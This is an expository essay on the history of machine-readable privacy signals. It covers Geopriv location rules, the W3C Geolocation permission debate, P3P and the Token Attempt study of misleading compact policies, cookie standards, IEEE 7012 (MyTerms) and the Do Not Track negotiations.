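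*A Presence-based GEOPRIV Location Object Format* (Peterson, 2005) turned the design into a standard, RFC 4119. The record has a field for whether the recipient may pass the location on, another for when the recipient must delete it, a link to fuller rules held elsewhere, and a space for a human-readable notice. If the Rule Maker has expressed no preference, the sender must set the first field to "no". The default for deletion is 24 hours.

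Engineers had trouble with the yes-or-no field for years. Internet phone calls pass through several intermediate servers, and some read the caller's location to decide where to send the call, which matters when someone dials an emergency number. It was unclear whether a server could pass a call to the next one if the location was marked "no". In August 2009 the IETF published a separate document concluding that passing the location along the call's normal route counts as delivery, while giving it to an outside party counts as retransmission.

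The field also had a simpler problem. Peterson defined its value as true or false but used "yes" and "no" in his examples, which software that follows the definition will reject. Someone reported the error in 2008. In *A Comprehensive Errata for 'retransmission-allowed' XML Element*, Rosen and Martin (2025) found the same mistake in five of the 13 later RFCs that include examples of the field. Their draft corrects all of them. Its stated plan is to change every "yes" to "true", but one sentence changes a "yes" to "false".

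### Why the browser interface left the rules out

In 2008 the W3C was designing the Geolocation interface, which lets a web page get the user's location from the browser. Members of the Geopriv group and the CDT wanted the interface to return Geopriv's rules along with the coordinates. The W3C group met them that December, and they argued for a day, according to the minutes (W3C, *Geolocation Face to Face December 2008*, 2008).

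John Morris of the CDT, a co-author of the Geopriv requirements, argued that people on the web must either accept a site's terms or go without. Rules sent with a user's location would let users state their own terms. He conceded that a browser could not enforce the rules. But American regulators act against companies that violate customers' clear expectations, and a rule attached to every location would make those expectations clear. This would also make it harder for the police to obtain the records. Morris wanted the rules to be mandatory because he thought nobody would implement an optional version. He also thought the group had one chance to act, because the makers of early browsers had added cookies without such protections and lawmakers had struggled to undo the results.

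The browser makers objected mainly to the defaults. Ian Hickson of Google said usability studies showed that most people never change their settings, so nearly every location would arrive with the strictest rules. A site built to show users' locations to their friends would receive "do not pass this on" from people who had just asked it to share their location. Its developers would conclude that the rules did not reflect what users wanted and would ignore them, even for the few people who meant them. Because Geopriv wrote "no" for people who had expressed no preference, sites could not distinguish them from people who had chosen "no".

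Other objections were more practical. Mozilla's representative said a screen full of privacy settings would confuse people and might suggest that the browser could guarantee how a site behaved. Sites could already ask for users' preferences on an ordinary form. People also typed sensitive information other than location into web pages, so any solution belonged at a higher level than one interface. He found it "very weird to build APIs with lawsuits in mind" (APIs are interfaces that programs use). Dirk Seggers, who spoke about European law, asked "who are we to decide what values should be there?" A 24-hour limit might be stricter than American law required and looser than some European rules allowed. Morris replied that technical bodies set such policies whether they know it or not.

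Mozilla's representative offered a compromise in which a site could choose to request the rules. Morris rejected it because the legal argument depended on sending the rules even to sites that did not want them, so that no company could claim ignorance. Representatives of Google, Mozilla and Opera then doubted that their companies would build the feature at all, and the chairs recorded that the group had not reached consensus to adopt it.

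Roessler (2009), writing for the W3C's staff in *geolocation update*, gave a further reason. Geopriv had grown out of emergency calling, where a location passes between machines and no user is available to answer a question. In a browser, the user is at the screen, so the W3C group based its protection on permission. A browser must not send a location without the user's express consent, which the user can later withdraw. When the Geopriv chairs objected again, the W3C group replied that privacy protection belonged in a general framework for access to devices, which another group would develop. Barnes and Cooper (2009), answering for the Geopriv chairs in *Re*, accepted that the process had ended but did not accept the decision.

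The permission model was easy to adopt. *Privacy Issues of the W3C Geolocation API* notes that web developers only had to write a script, and no other part of the web had to change. The interface is still in use, and the W3C issued an updated Recommendation in March 2026 (PPC Land, *W3C updates Geolocation API standard*, 2026). The specification also told sites to respect users' privacy after receiving their location. In its 2010 *Response to Last call comments from CDT*, the CDT wrote that early research had found that almost all sites using the interface largely ignored those instructions.

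This finding supports the CDT's complaint that the final text was weak, but it also supports Hickson. In 2008 he pointed out that more than 90 percent of web pages broke the W3C's own rules for writing them, and he doubted that sites would follow unenforced rules in an interface. Morris's answer relied on regulators, and nobody has tested it on the web. At a session in November 2025 the W3C's engineers were still discussing what to do, and one participant recalled the 2008 decision as "heated" and controversial. According to the minutes, W3C's *Geolocation and Privacy* (2025), the current proposals would have browsers send a less precise location. A site would then not receive a street address it could misuse, but if it collected several blurred locations for the same person, it might be able to average them and find the original.

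### What each device costs

PICS and Geopriv used most of the devices that a drafter has for fitting several answers into one format.

Plural vocabularies, as in PICS, let groups with different values each define their own terms, but labels from different vocabularies are hard to compare. Suppose three vocabularies are each used by a third of parents. A small site that labels itself in only one is unlabelled for the other two thirds, and those who block unlabelled pages will never see it. Labelling in all three triples the work. Publishers will therefore tend to favour one or two popular vocabularies, and whoever controls those gains much of the power that the format was supposed to spread.

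An extension registry is a public list of terms that people can add to without rewriting the standard. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority keeps most of the IETF's lists. Peterson set up registries for the methods of finding a location and for details of who supplied it, but none for the disputed rules on use. Those could be extended only through the link to fuller rules. Older software will not recognise terms added to a registry later. Ignoring a new term does no harm if it grants a permission, but overrides the user's choice if it adds a restriction. Morris told the W3C meeting that Geopriv's linked rules could only add permissions, so a site that never fetched them would err on the side of privacy. Google's representative had read the text differently, and Morris accepted that it was unclear. A drafter who allows extensions should specify in the first version whether they can add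 restrictions or only permissions.

The draft AI preferences use an explicit "unknown" value for silence, which distinguishes people who have said nothing from people who have refused. Such a value would have met part of Hickson's objection to Geopriv. However, each added value multiplies the cases a receiver has to handle. Five yes-or-no fields produce 32 combinations, and adding a third value to each raises that to 243. Receivers may also treat "unknown" differently, so the same record can lead to different results at two companies.

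Leaving the value out can be worse. A company that matched internet addresses to places knew only that many addresses were somewhere in the United States. Its format called for coordinates, so it entered a point near the middle of the country, which fell on a farm in Kansas. The journalist Kashmir Hill reported that police and angry strangers kept arriving there looking for criminals. Participants at the W3C session in 2025 raised this case and noted that the Geolocation interface does report how accurate a location is, but that many developers put a dot on the map without checking the accuracy. Developers would be less likely to make that mistake if the interface could return "Atlanta" instead of the coordinates of Atlanta's city hall.

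Expiry dates let an answer lapse, which helps when people change their minds or the law changes. PICS put one on the label, while Geopriv put one on the recipient's right to keep the data. The drafter has to specify what happens after expiry. If software treats an expired PICS label as no label, parents who block unlabelled pages will also block any site whose owner forgets to renew its label. Deletion dates are harder to meet, because ordinary server logs may keep a location after the main database has deleted it. Morris defended Geopriv's 24-hour default partly by arguing that instant deletion was unrealistic.

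Rules that travel with data give the most protection in principle, since the recipient cannot claim never to have seen them. They also depend the most on other people's software. Every program that handles the record must understand the rule, preserve it and pass it on, and the rule is lost if a company copies the location into a database that has no column for the rule. The phone-call dispute shows that even one yes-or-no rule can need a separate RFC to explain who must follow it.

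A drafter will rarely need all of these. An expiry date may add little to a signal that a site owner can change at any time, such as a line in robots.txt. Rules that travel with the data matter more when the data will be passed on many times, which is also when they are most burdensome.

### The categories already decide something

Even with these devices, someone has to choose which categories exist. The RSACi vocabulary, a popular choice for PICS labels, rated language, nudity, sex and violence. It had no category for racist propaganda, which a parent might worry about. PICS also required numbers instead of free text, so a war documentary and a horror film could receive the same score for violence. Anyone could write a competing vocabulary, but somebody then had to label pages with it. Resnick acknowledged that a widely adopted vocabulary encourages people to make "lazy decisions that do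 not reflect their values". His example was parents who disagree with the criteria for film ratings but still forbid their children to see anything rated PG-13, because judging each film takes too long.

Geopriv made a similar choice. Cuellar and colleagues had wanted rules to cover the purposes for which a recipient may use a location, but the core fields in Peterson's format cover only sharing and retention. A customer could tell a pizza company not to share her address and to delete it within a day. But if her main concern was that the company would use it that same evening to charge her more because she lives in a wealthy area, she had no field in which to forbid that.

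Leaving the rules out did not avoid the problem for the W3C's browser makers, because a permission box also limits the choices a user can express. She can allow a site to know her location or refuse, but she cannot set conditions. That suits people who think consent to a use is enough, while those who think consent should come with conditions must rely on the law or on the site's own settings.

A working group can check for this before publishing by asking someone from each side of the dispute to write their actual preference in the draft format. Another participant, who has not heard the preference explained, then says what the entry means. If that reading differs from what the writer meant, either a category is missing or its definition is unclear. The group may still leave the category out, since each addition has the drawbacks described above, but it should then record whose preference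 the format cannot express and why.

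## Why P3P collapsed

The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) had twelve terms for the purposes a company may use data for, while Geopriv's core fields had no place for purposes. The W3C began the project in 1997 and made P3P 1.0 a Recommendation on 16 April 2002. According to W3C (2002), the drafters included privacy advocates, data protection commissioners and e-commerce companies. By then six of the ten most popular websites and 30 percent of the top 100 used P3P, according to Lorrie Cranor, one of its designers, in InternetNews' *Finally, Agreement on P3P*. In 2010, Cranor and three colleagues showed that thousands of sites were sending P3P policies that were false, incomplete or meaningless.

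### How P3P worked

Under P3P, websites described what they did with visitors' data, while visitors' preferences stayed in their own browsers. In Geopriv, people instead sent out rules with their data for others to follow.

Cranor, Langheinrich and colleagues (2000), in *The Platform for Privacy Preferences 1.0 (P3P1.0) Specification*, explain how P3P works using the example of a shopper named Sheila, who visits an online catalogue. Her browser first requests a file at a fixed location on the site, /w3c/p3p.xml. It should not send cookies with this request, because it does not yet know the site's practices. The file lists which policy covers which part of the site, since the site might only keep server logs for the home page but collect a name, address and card number at checkout. The browser then downloads the policy for the page Sheila wants.

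A policy consists of statements, each of which connects some data to purposes, recipients and a retention period. This one could cover her telephone number at the checkout:

```
<STATEMENT>
 <PURPOSE><current/><telemarketing required="opt-out"/></PURPOSE>
 <RECIPIENT><ours/></RECIPIENT>
 <RETENTION><legal-requirement/></RETENTION>
 <DATA-GROUP>
  <DATA ref="#user.home-info.telecom.telephone"/>
 </DATA-GROUP>
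</STATEMENT>
```

The shop uses the number to complete the order and, unless Sheila opts out, to make sales calls. Only the shop and its agents receive the number. Once those purposes are met, the shop may keep it only as long as a law or a possible legal claim requires, for example while customers can still dispute a payment.

Finally, the browser compares the statement with the preferences Sheila has stored. If she wants a warning whenever a site would use her number for anything beyond the current order, the telemarketing entry triggers one, and she can cancel or continue. If the shop made no sales calls, she would see no warning. Either way, she would not have to read the shop's privacy policy, which was the point of the design. The W3C also drafted APPEL, a language for writing sets of preferences that people could load into their browsers.

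*The Platform for Privacy Preferences 1.1 (P3P1.1) Specification* (Cranor, Dobbs et al., 2006) lists 12 purposes, six kinds of recipient, five retention periods and 17 categories of data. Some of the distinctions are subtle. "Pseudo-analysis" means studying visitors' habits through profiles that carry an ID code instead of a name, and "pseudo-decision" means using such a profile to change what a visitor sees. For every purpose except completing the current activity, a site can declare that it uses data always, only if the visitor opts in, or unless the visitor opts out. A single statement can therefore combine purposes in more than eight million ways.

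P3P policies listed only what a site did with data, and, unusually, leaving out a purpose counted as a promise not to use the data for it. This kept policies short and stopped sites from hiding a practice by not mentioning it. It also let a site make the strictest promise available by sending almost nothing.

The specification included no technical way to make sites keep their promises, and its authors left enforcement to laws and self-regulatory programmes.

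### What the drafters cut

Early versions of P3P did more. In a 1998 design (W3C 1998), a site would propose how it wanted to use a visitor's data, and the visitor could agree or send back a counter-proposal through the browser. The protocol would then transfer the data. Sheila might have offered her phone number for the delivery but refused sales calls.

In November 1999 Cranor told the W3C's public comments list that P3P no longer let websites and users reach explicit agreements and no longer defined a way to transfer data. The specification published a year later explained that the group had removed significant sections so that companies could build and deploy a first version quickly. It said a later version might restore them, but version 1.1 did not.

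Removing negotiation made P3P much easier to build, because a site only had to publish some files. But a visitor who disliked a site's policy could now only leave, block the site's cookies or put up with the policy. The two sides also no longer agreed to the same terms, so the visitor had no record of an agreement to show a court.

### Compact policies and Internet Explorer's cookie rule

A full policy typically ran to several kilobytes, and fetching one before accepting a cookie took time. P3P therefore included an optional short form, the compact policy, which a server could send in an HTTP header along with the cookie. A compact policy is a string of three- or four-letter codes called tokens. The specification required any site that sent a compact policy to have a matching full policy and to make its compact statements in good faith.

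Internet Explorer 6, which Microsoft released in 2001, and versions 7 and 8 used compact policies to decide which cookies to accept. *Token Attempt* (Leon, Cranor and colleagues, 2010) describes the rule at the default setting, which the vast majority of users never changed. The browser classed a cookie as unsatisfactory if the site used it to collect personally identifiable information without letting the visitor opt in or out. It kept an unsatisfactory cookie from the site the visitor was on for that session only, and rejected one from a third party, such as an advertiser whose banner appeared on the page. It also rejected any third-party cookie without a compact policy.

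Leon and colleagues found the following compact policy on 4,360 sites:

```
NOI ADM DEV PSAi COM NAV OUR OTRo STP IND DEM
```

| Token | What the site claims |
|---|---|
| NOI | It keeps nothing that it has linked to the visitor's identity |
| ADM | It uses the data to run the website |
| DEV | It uses the data for research and development |
| PSAi | It studies visitors under ID codes, but only those who opt in |
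| COM | It collects details of the visitor's computer |
| NAV | It records which pages the visitor opens |
| OUR | It shares data with companies that help it fulfil requests |
| OTRo | It shares data with partners that may have other privacy practices, unless the visitor opts out |
| STP | It keeps data only as long as the purpose requires |
| IND | It may keep data indefinitely |
| DEM | It collects demographic data such as age or income |

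STP and IND can appear together because a compact policy merges all the statements of the full policy. If a site deletes its logs after two weeks but keeps survey answers forever, its compact policy contains both tokens, and a reader cannot tell which applies to which data. Version 1.1 added curly brackets to keep the statements apart.

Internet Explorer accepted cookies that came with this string. NOI means that the site claims to keep no identified information, so the browser found no data use that required giving the visitor a choice.

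The browser's default rule also accepted much more intrusive policies. The policy string from Microsoft's own live.com included PHY and ONL for postal and email addresses, FIN for financial information, SAMo for sharing with other companies and TELo for telephone marketing. The final "o" in SAMo and TELo promises an opt-out, which was enough to satisfy the rule. If the string had included TEL instead of TELo, meaning that visitors could not refuse sales calls, the browser would have classed the cookie as unsatisfactory. Microsoft had thus built one side of a value dispute into the default: companies may use people's details for marketing as long as people can opt out.

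The browser checked only for bad combinations of tokens. It ignored tokens it did not recognise and did not check whether the required ones were there. A site could therefore keep its cookie by sending one made-up word, but could lose it by disclosing that users could not opt out of sales calls.

### What Token Attempt measured

In August 2010 Leon and colleagues crawled 55,636 web addresses. Most came from the cache of Privacy Finder, a search engine that used P3P data. They added the 100 most-visited websites, 3,417 sites with a privacy seal from the certification company TRUSTe, and 75 advertising networks. They collected compact policies from 33,139 sites.

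Software cannot check from outside whether a policy is true, because that requires knowing what the site does. The team looked for three kinds of error that software can detect: invalid tokens, missing required tokens, and tokens that contradict each other. For example, a site's tokens contradict each other if they declare telephone marketing but not the collection of any contact details. The team left out one common, harmless mistake, an unnecessary "a" after the token CUR, which was the only fault on 5,295 sites.

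"Token Attempt," a 2010 study of P3P compact policies, found errors on 11,176 of 33,139 sites, or 34 percent. A script applying Internet Explorer's default rule rejected only 263 of the faulty policies, so the browser would have accepted more than 97 percent of them.

Error-free policies passed even more often, with the rule rejecting only 118 of the 21,963. Internet Explorer accepted almost every compact policy, so the 97 percent does not show that it let bad policies through while stopping good ones. In effect, it required a third party to send a policy, whatever the content. This may be partly because sites adjusted their policy strings until the browser accepted them.

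The sample behind the 34 percent error rate was not random, and a few companies that host many sites account for a large part of it. Six domains produced nearly 40 percent of the faulty policies, and the web host Tripod alone produced 2,575. Counting each distinct policy only once per domain lowers the share with errors to 24 percent. But the method could not detect policies that followed all the rules and were still untrue, so the real share of misleading policies was probably higher.

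### How the same strings spread

Many of the policies were identical, and the team used a search engine to trace them. One source was Microsoft's support site. When a web page loaded another site inside a frame, Internet Explorer treated the framed site as a third party, even if the same company ran both, and could reject its cookies. This broke shops and login pages. As a fix, the support site suggested sending the compact policy "CAO PSA OUR", which lacks the required tokens for what kind of data the site collects and how long it keeps that data. The string appeared on 2,756 sites, nearly a quarter of all those with errors, and only 31 of them had a full policy.

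The eleven-token string in the table came from a June 2002 post on an O'Reilly blog. The blogger recommended the string because it "enables your cookie to survive any privacy setting". Of the 4,360 sites that sent it, 12 had a full policy. The string contains no errors that software can detect, so the study counted all of those sites as correct when calculating its 34 percent figure.

Leon and colleagues checked 30 of the 4,360 sites by hand. They found no human-readable privacy policy at 15 of them, including Harvard's economics department and a site under house.gov, the domain of the US House of Representatives. The policies at the other 15 did not match the string. Only one of the 30 sites had a valid full P3P policy, which also did not match the string and was gone by September.

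A warning may have kept websites from copying one example P3P string. Someone posted the string on a popular question-and-answer site but told readers that they would be lying if they used it and it did not describe their own practices. The researchers did not find the string anywhere in their data and credited the warning, though one missing string is weak evidence.

Most people who copied these strings were trying to fix a broken website. They could find a string that worked by searching for the problem, without knowing anything about P3P.

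### HONK, AMZN and DSP LAW

Some of the largest websites did not send a plausible compact policy. During preliminary work in 2009, Leon and colleagues found that Facebook's was the single word "HONK". By August 2010 Facebook had replaced it with "DSP LAW". These are real tokens, meaning that the site has a way of resolving privacy disputes and that a law mentioned in its privacy policy may determine the remedy, but neither describes any data. Amazon sent "AMZN", and the film database IMDb sent "IMDB". Google had an error-free string at the time, but no full policy to go with it.

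In the 2006 version of P3P, Cranor and colleagues specify that a token the browser does not recognise counts as absent, so Amazon's "AMZN" was an empty policy. Omitting a practice from a policy meant promising not to do it, so Amazon was in effect claiming that it collected nothing through the cookie. Facebook's string implied the same, but its privacy policy for human readers mentioned using cookies for advertising.

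Ignoring unknown tokens is normally good engineering because it lets old software cope with new terms. Treating omissions as promises is also defensible. Combining the two rules created the loophole, which the drafters could have closed by specifying that a compact policy without the required tokens counted as no policy. Internet Explorer would then have rejected third-party cookies sent with such a policy. In December 2000, the working group still listed as unfinished the question of what browsers should do with a policy whose syntax was invalid.

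Leon and colleagues inferred that Facebook, Amazon and IMDb sent their P3P strings to get past the browser's filter. They based this on the strings themselves and do not report asking the companies. The inference is strong for "AMZN", because it is hard to think of another reason to send it. It is weaker for a site such as Hulu, whose string contained a typing error (OPTa for OTPa) and the token NID, which means that the site collects nothing identifiable. Hulu's privacy policy said the company might link cookies to personal information, and this mismatch could be carelessness or deceit.

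### Four explanations

People who worked on P3P tended to blame the browsers. The working group gave up on version 1.1 in 2006, and the note announcing this, co-edited by Rigo Wenning of the W3C, cites a lack of support from implementers. Browsers did little with the full policies, and Internet Explorer's filter relied on the compact ones. In Mozilla's bug tracker, a developer called mconnor filed *Remove p3p from the default build*, describing the code as "really not used by anyone" and complaining of a status icon that appeared and never went away. Another developer replied that anyone could say that about a component they did not personally use. The drafters evidently agreed that browsers explained P3P badly, because version 1.1 included guidelines for browser makers and a plain-language translation of every term.

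Internet Explorer's failure to check policy strings did more damage to P3P than poor displays did. Poor displays explain why the public never asked for P3P, but not why a site would use a string such as "AMZN", and a clearer display of false policies would have misled more people. Leon and colleagues expected sites to correct their errors if the browser rejected faulty policies, but warned that errors which are harder to detect might then increase. The 4,360 sites with the O'Reilly string suggest that such errors would have increased, since a site owner could copy a valid string as easily as an invalid one.

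P3P may also have collapsed because false statements carried no penalty. At a W3C workshop in 2002, regulators from several countries agreed that a P3P policy "constitutes a representation to consumers on which they can be expected to rely". The US Federal Trade Commission had already punished companies for deceptive privacy policies written in ordinary English. By 2010 it had not acted against a machine-readable one, although Leon and colleagues believed that it had the power to do so. The US government did make rules about publishing such policies, including 2003 guidance for federal agencies cited in *Many Failures*, the World Privacy Forum's history of privacy self-regulation. Private oversight did not prevent errors either. Among TRUSTe-certified sites with compact policies, 34 percent had errors, the same share as in the whole sample.

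The best evidence that incentives mattered comes from comparing the two forms of policy. The specification required every site with a compact policy to also have a full one, and no regulator punished sites for lacking either. But Internet Explorer's cookie rule rewarded only the compact form, and 79 percent of the sites that sent one had no full policy.

The third explanation is P3P's complexity, which accounts for a different set of errors. Some website owners wrote TIA instead of TAI. Some used CUS, apparently for a "customization" purpose that was in the December 2000 specification but not in the final one. Others declared both that they collected no identifiable data and that they collected email addresses. Full policies were no better, even though publishing one did not help a site get past the cookie filter. Leon and colleagues cite an earlier study that found syntax errors in 73 percent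 of 14,720 full policies.

One way to tell a muddled site from an evasive one is to look at whether it had gone to the trouble of writing a full policy:

| Problem with the compact policy | Sites | Share with a full policy |
|---|---|---|
| None found | 21,963 | 26.9% |
| Decisions about individuals, but no identifying data declared | 1,059 | 40.0% |
| "Nothing identifiable", but identifying data declared | 366 | 34.7% |
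| Marketing contact, but no contact details declared | 3,899 | 8.2% |
| Required tokens missing | 6,402 | 7.0% |
| Tokens that do not exist | 3,839 | 6.7% |

The sites in the second and third rows seem to have tried to use P3P but misunderstood its terms. Those in the last two rows mostly had no actual policy behind the string. The second group is much larger, which suggests that complexity was the smaller problem. The two problems overlap, though, because sites are more tempted to copy a policy when writing one is hard.

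The fourth explanation predates all the data. In June 2000 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a Washington advocacy group, and the anti-marketing group Junkbusters attacked P3P in *Pretty Poor Privacy* (2000). They called it "complex and confusing" and said it failed to meet baseline standards for privacy protection and would make it harder for people to protect themselves. The following month, Salon (2000) reported that both groups considered P3P a Trojan horse that the Clinton administration and companies such as Microsoft would use to promote self-regulation and delay a privacy law. Vice President Al Gore had praised P3P, and the White House had put a P3P policy on its home page.

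The librarian Karen Coyle objected to P3P itself. The CDT, which later argued for Geopriv's rules at the W3C, supported it. In *A Response to "P3P and Privacy"*, Coyle (2000) told the CDT that they disagreed about "whether P3P should exist at all", a disagreement that no improvement to the vocabulary could have resolved. The CDT thought it was worth telling people what a site does with their data whether or not there was a law, while Coyle and EPIC thought this risked making practices that ought to be illegal look like a matter of consumer choice.

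The critics were right that P3P could not protect privacy by itself, as its specification had already stated. It is much harder to establish whether P3P delayed legislation. Congress passed no general privacy law while P3P was in use, but it might not have passed one without P3P either. There is also little sign that the criticism slowed adoption, since many of the top 100 sites had adopted P3P by April 2002.

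The two sides had moved closer by 2010. Cranor, who had served on the specification's steering group (IAPP, *Experts say P3P lacks transparency*, 2010), now concluded with Leon and other co-authors that users could not rely on these policies unless regulators acted. The two sides still disagreed about what regulators should act on. Leon and colleagues wanted them to punish false statements, which would still let a company make sales calls that nobody could refuse, as long as its policy said so. Critics who favored a privacy law wanted to restrict the practice itself.

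Of the four, the lack of a penalty, together with Internet Explorer rewarding sites for sending any string, best explains the false policies. The browser makers' lack of interest best explains why the W3C stopped work. Neither explanation depends on the dispute between Coyle and the CDT, and P3P might have failed in the same way if they had agreed.

### Retirement

The W3C published P3P 1.1 in November 2006 as a working group note rather than a Recommendation. The group considered the text usable and offered to resume work if enough implementers came forward. On 30 August 2018 the W3C retired version 1.1, and its Technical Architecture Group warned readers not to implement it as it stood. W3C's *P3P Specification Working Group* page now also lists version 1.0 and the APPEL preference language as retired.

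### IEEE 7012 and the return of negotiation

A newer standard, IEEE 7012, revives the idea that P3P's drafters removed in 1999. IEEE, an engineering association that publishes standards, approved a project on machine-readable privacy terms in December 2017. According to IEEE (2026), its board approved the resulting standard on 4 November 2025, and IEEE published it on 20 January 2026. The standard is active and free to download. Doc Searls chaired the working group. Customer Commons, an organisation that supported the standard, coined its popular name, MyTerms, and registered it as a trademark.

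Under MyTerms, according to IEEE's *Individual Defined Privacy Terms Roadmap*, which describes a follow-up project, individuals act as the first party to a contract and offer their privacy requirements as its terms. Both sides store a copy of any agreement they reach. Sheila's browser would send the shop her terms, for example that it may use her number only for the delivery, instead of comparing the shop's policy with her preferences. The shop would then have to decide whether to accept.

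MyTerms corrects two of P3P's weaknesses. If a shop agrees not to make sales calls to a customer and then calls her anyway, it has broken a contract, so she can act without waiting for a regulator. And because the agreement exists only if the shop accepts her terms, the shop can't get the benefit by sending a meaningless word, as a site could with P3P. MyTerms also goes further than Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control, later browser signals that state a user's wish without seeking a signed agreement.

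Adoption of MyTerms is at an early stage. In May 2026 its promoters held a workshop at CPDP, a data protection conference, and invited potential deployers and privacy regulators to discuss how the standard could work (CPDP, *IEEE 7012/ MyTerms in Practice*). The technical details of the exchange were also still at the proposal stage that month. *MyTerms Contract Negotiation Protocol (MCNP)* (Curtis, 2026), an individual's Internet-Draft due to expire on 21 November 2026, set out how the two sides would host, negotiate, sign and audit contracts.

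The harder problem is giving companies a reason to respond. P3P spread because a dominant browser rejected third-party cookies from companies that ignored it. A company that ignores a MyTerms proposal breaks no contract, because it hasn't agreed to one. It would respond only if it feared losing customers or if a law required it to.

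## Setting the default and tying the signal to law

Companies could safely ignore most earlier privacy signals, just as they can ignore a MyTerms proposal. People tried to change this with protective defaults, which would cover everyone who never opens a settings menu, and with laws that made companies respond. The IETF tried a default for cookies in 1997.

### The cookie rule that browser makers ignored

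Netscape's browser had supported cookies since September 1994, and in December 1995 the IETF formed a small group to write a standard for them. Two months later its members noticed a problem with pages built from several sources. When a newspaper's page includes an advertisement, the reader's browser may fetch the picture from an advertising network, whose server can send its own cookie even though the reader chose to visit only the newspaper and may never have heard of the network.

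In *HTTP State Management Mechanism* (RFC 2109), Kristol and Montulli (1997) told browser makers to refuse third-party cookies, or to accept them only if the user had turned on an option that was off by default. They also suggested that browsers ask on closing whether to keep any cookies, with "no" as the default. Although Montulli had written Netscape's original cookie specification, Netscape and Microsoft "basically ignored" the standard, according to *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025), and kept accepting third-party cookies by default.

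Kristol's *HTTP Cookies* (2001) offers a commercial explanation. Both companies gave their browsers away and sold server software, so their paying customers were businesses with websites. Those businesses wanted targeted advertising, which was easiest with third-party cookies. The advertising networks had not known that the IETF was writing a standard that affected them, and the group had known little about the networks. When the RFC appeared, the networks protested that it threatened their business. Kristol answered that it threatened only one way of doing business, since a network can show an advertisement without a profile of the reader.

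The group kept its default, but by August 1997 the discussion was going in circles. Kristol took out the disputed rule, got agreement on the engineering by February 1998, and then put the rule back. Nobody commented, but that probably did not mean they agreed. One critic, who worked for a major vendor, had more or less told Kristol that the company would never support the standard, and a company with that plan has little reason to argue about the wording. After another long delay, the text came out in October 2000 as RFC 2965, which the major browser makers also largely ignored.

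Netscape added an option to refuse third-party cookies but left it off by default. Kristol cited a 2001 measurement in which users rejected fewer than 1 percent of cookies over more than a billion page views. He warned that the result was hard to interpret, because people might not mind cookies, might not know what they do, or might have given up on clumsy controls. Google later planned to remove third-party cookies from Chrome but had abandoned the plan by the end of 2025 (Figueiredo and Newman, 2025, *As Meta, Google find cookies hard to give up*).

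### Do Not Track: the header came before its meaning

Tene and Hughes (2014), in *The Promise and Shortcomings of Privacy Multistakeholder Policymaking*, trace Do Not Track to October 2007, when a coalition led by the CDT asked the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) for a national list like the one for people who refuse telemarketing calls. Advertisers would register the domains they used for tracking, and users could download the list to limit it. In July 2009 Christopher Soghoian and Sid Stamm built a prototype Firefox add-on, according to PPC Land's *Explaining DNT*, and the idea became a browser header. A year later the FTC's chairman, Jon Leibowitz, departed from a prepared statement to the Senate and called for an industry-led version. The header was one line in each request:

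```
DNT: 1
```

A 1 meant that the user did not want to be tracked, and a 0 meant that the user accepted tracking. Browsers left out the header if the user had not chosen. The header did not block any tracking. In the Berkeley dissertation *Enacting Privacy in Internet Standards*, Doty (2020) calls Do Not Track "expressive rather than self-enforcing" because it relies on the cooperation of many parties.

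Internet Explorer 9 and Firefox 4 shipped with the signal eight days apart in March 2011. The W3C working group that was to decide what the signal meant first met that September. It split the job into two documents, a mostly technical one on how to send the preference and another on what a website had to do in response. Editors from the CDT and Google took charge of the second, *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (Brookman, West and colleagues, 2013), and the draft published that April was still far from agreed.

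The main obstacle was defining "tracking". A newspaper that counts its own readers collects some of the same data as a network that follows them across a thousand sites. At a workshop in Princeton in April 2011, participants hummed to show which of three definitions they preferred: all tracking, tracking for behavioural advertising only, or a broad definition with exceptions. The hums were about even, although nobody called the third an unacceptable starting point. Nearly three years later, the group's definition still depended on unanswered questions, such as which kinds of tracking to permit. Its issue tracker had at least 17 entries on how to distinguish the site a person is visiting from everyone else.

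Participants also disagreed about data with the names removed. Shane Wiley of Yahoo argued that a company could separate data from people by hashing, which uses a formula to turn each identifier into a scrambled code. Edward Felten of Princeton and Jonathan Mayer of Stanford answered that the data was still personal if someone could link the code back to the person. Tene and Hughes class this as a disagreement about facts, but it is also a dispute about values. Engineers can test how easily someone could reverse a given hash, but no test could settle how much risk of being identified people should have to accept.

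### Why the talks stalled

By March 2014 the group had held 105 conference calls, typically 90 minutes long, and eight face-to-face meetings. Participants had sent more than 9,000 messages and opened 242 issues. The group's original charter ran until July 2012.

Nobody was sure what counted as a decision. Mayer recalled that the chairs first said they needed agreement from the companies that tracked people, the browser makers and the participants who spoke for users. Later the group settled some points by having members type "+1" or "-1", which looked like a majority vote and made attendance matter. Membership cost a large company more than $68,000. The Digital Advertising Alliance (DAA), a coalition of trade associations, took part alongside its own member associations and some of their member companies. Mayer thought the aim was less to win votes than to make it very hard for the group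 to agree on anything the advertisers opposed. Small advertising companies also complained, because the fees and travel favoured multinationals. Privacy advocates who joined as invited experts paid no fee, but they worked unpaid against professional lobbyists.

The chairs could not break a deadlock. When one of them, Peter Swire, tried to push the group towards a text, participants on both sides questioned his authority to do so. Drafts began to appear that seemed to come from private negotiations, which angered the people left out. Doty examines an antitrust concern that arose over a possible compromise in the spring of 2013 and what it shows about the uses of transparency.

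Much of this account rests on six interviews that Tene and Hughes conducted, two of them with officials whose agencies ran similar talks. The numbers come from the W3C's public records and are more reliable than participants' claims about one another's motives.

### Microsoft switches the signal on

According to IAPP's *Do Not Track 2.0*, the DAA committed at a White House event in February 2012 to honouring Do Not Track within a year. Advertisers could accept this if the signal was off by default, because they expected most people to leave it off. On 31 May, Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send "DNT: 1" by default, and in August it confirmed the plan for the Windows 8 set-up screens. Versions of Internet Explorer ran on more than half of desktop computers.

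Microsoft's supporters could argue that most people would rather not be tracked and should not have to find a setting to say so. Advertisers could answer that a signal sent for everybody no longer expresses anyone's choice. Ian Hickson of Google had raised the same problem about Geopriv's strict defaults four years earlier. In a later, extreme case, the advertising exchange MoPub set its own "dnt" field to 1 on every request, according to its integration guide for bidders, cited by PPC Land, so buyers could not tell whether any user had asked for it.

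Everyone Tene and Hughes interviewed described Microsoft's decision as a disaster for the talks. One participant complained that the group had spent a year agreeing on "default off" before Microsoft abandoned the agreement to gain an advantage over Google and others. The advertisers hardened their position. Mayer thought the effect was more mixed, because the threat to the talks led privacy advocates to make sudden concessions. The advertisers hinted at concessions of their own when browser makers began to block tracking directly. Mozilla, for instance, announced in February 2013 that Firefox would block third-party cookies automatically.

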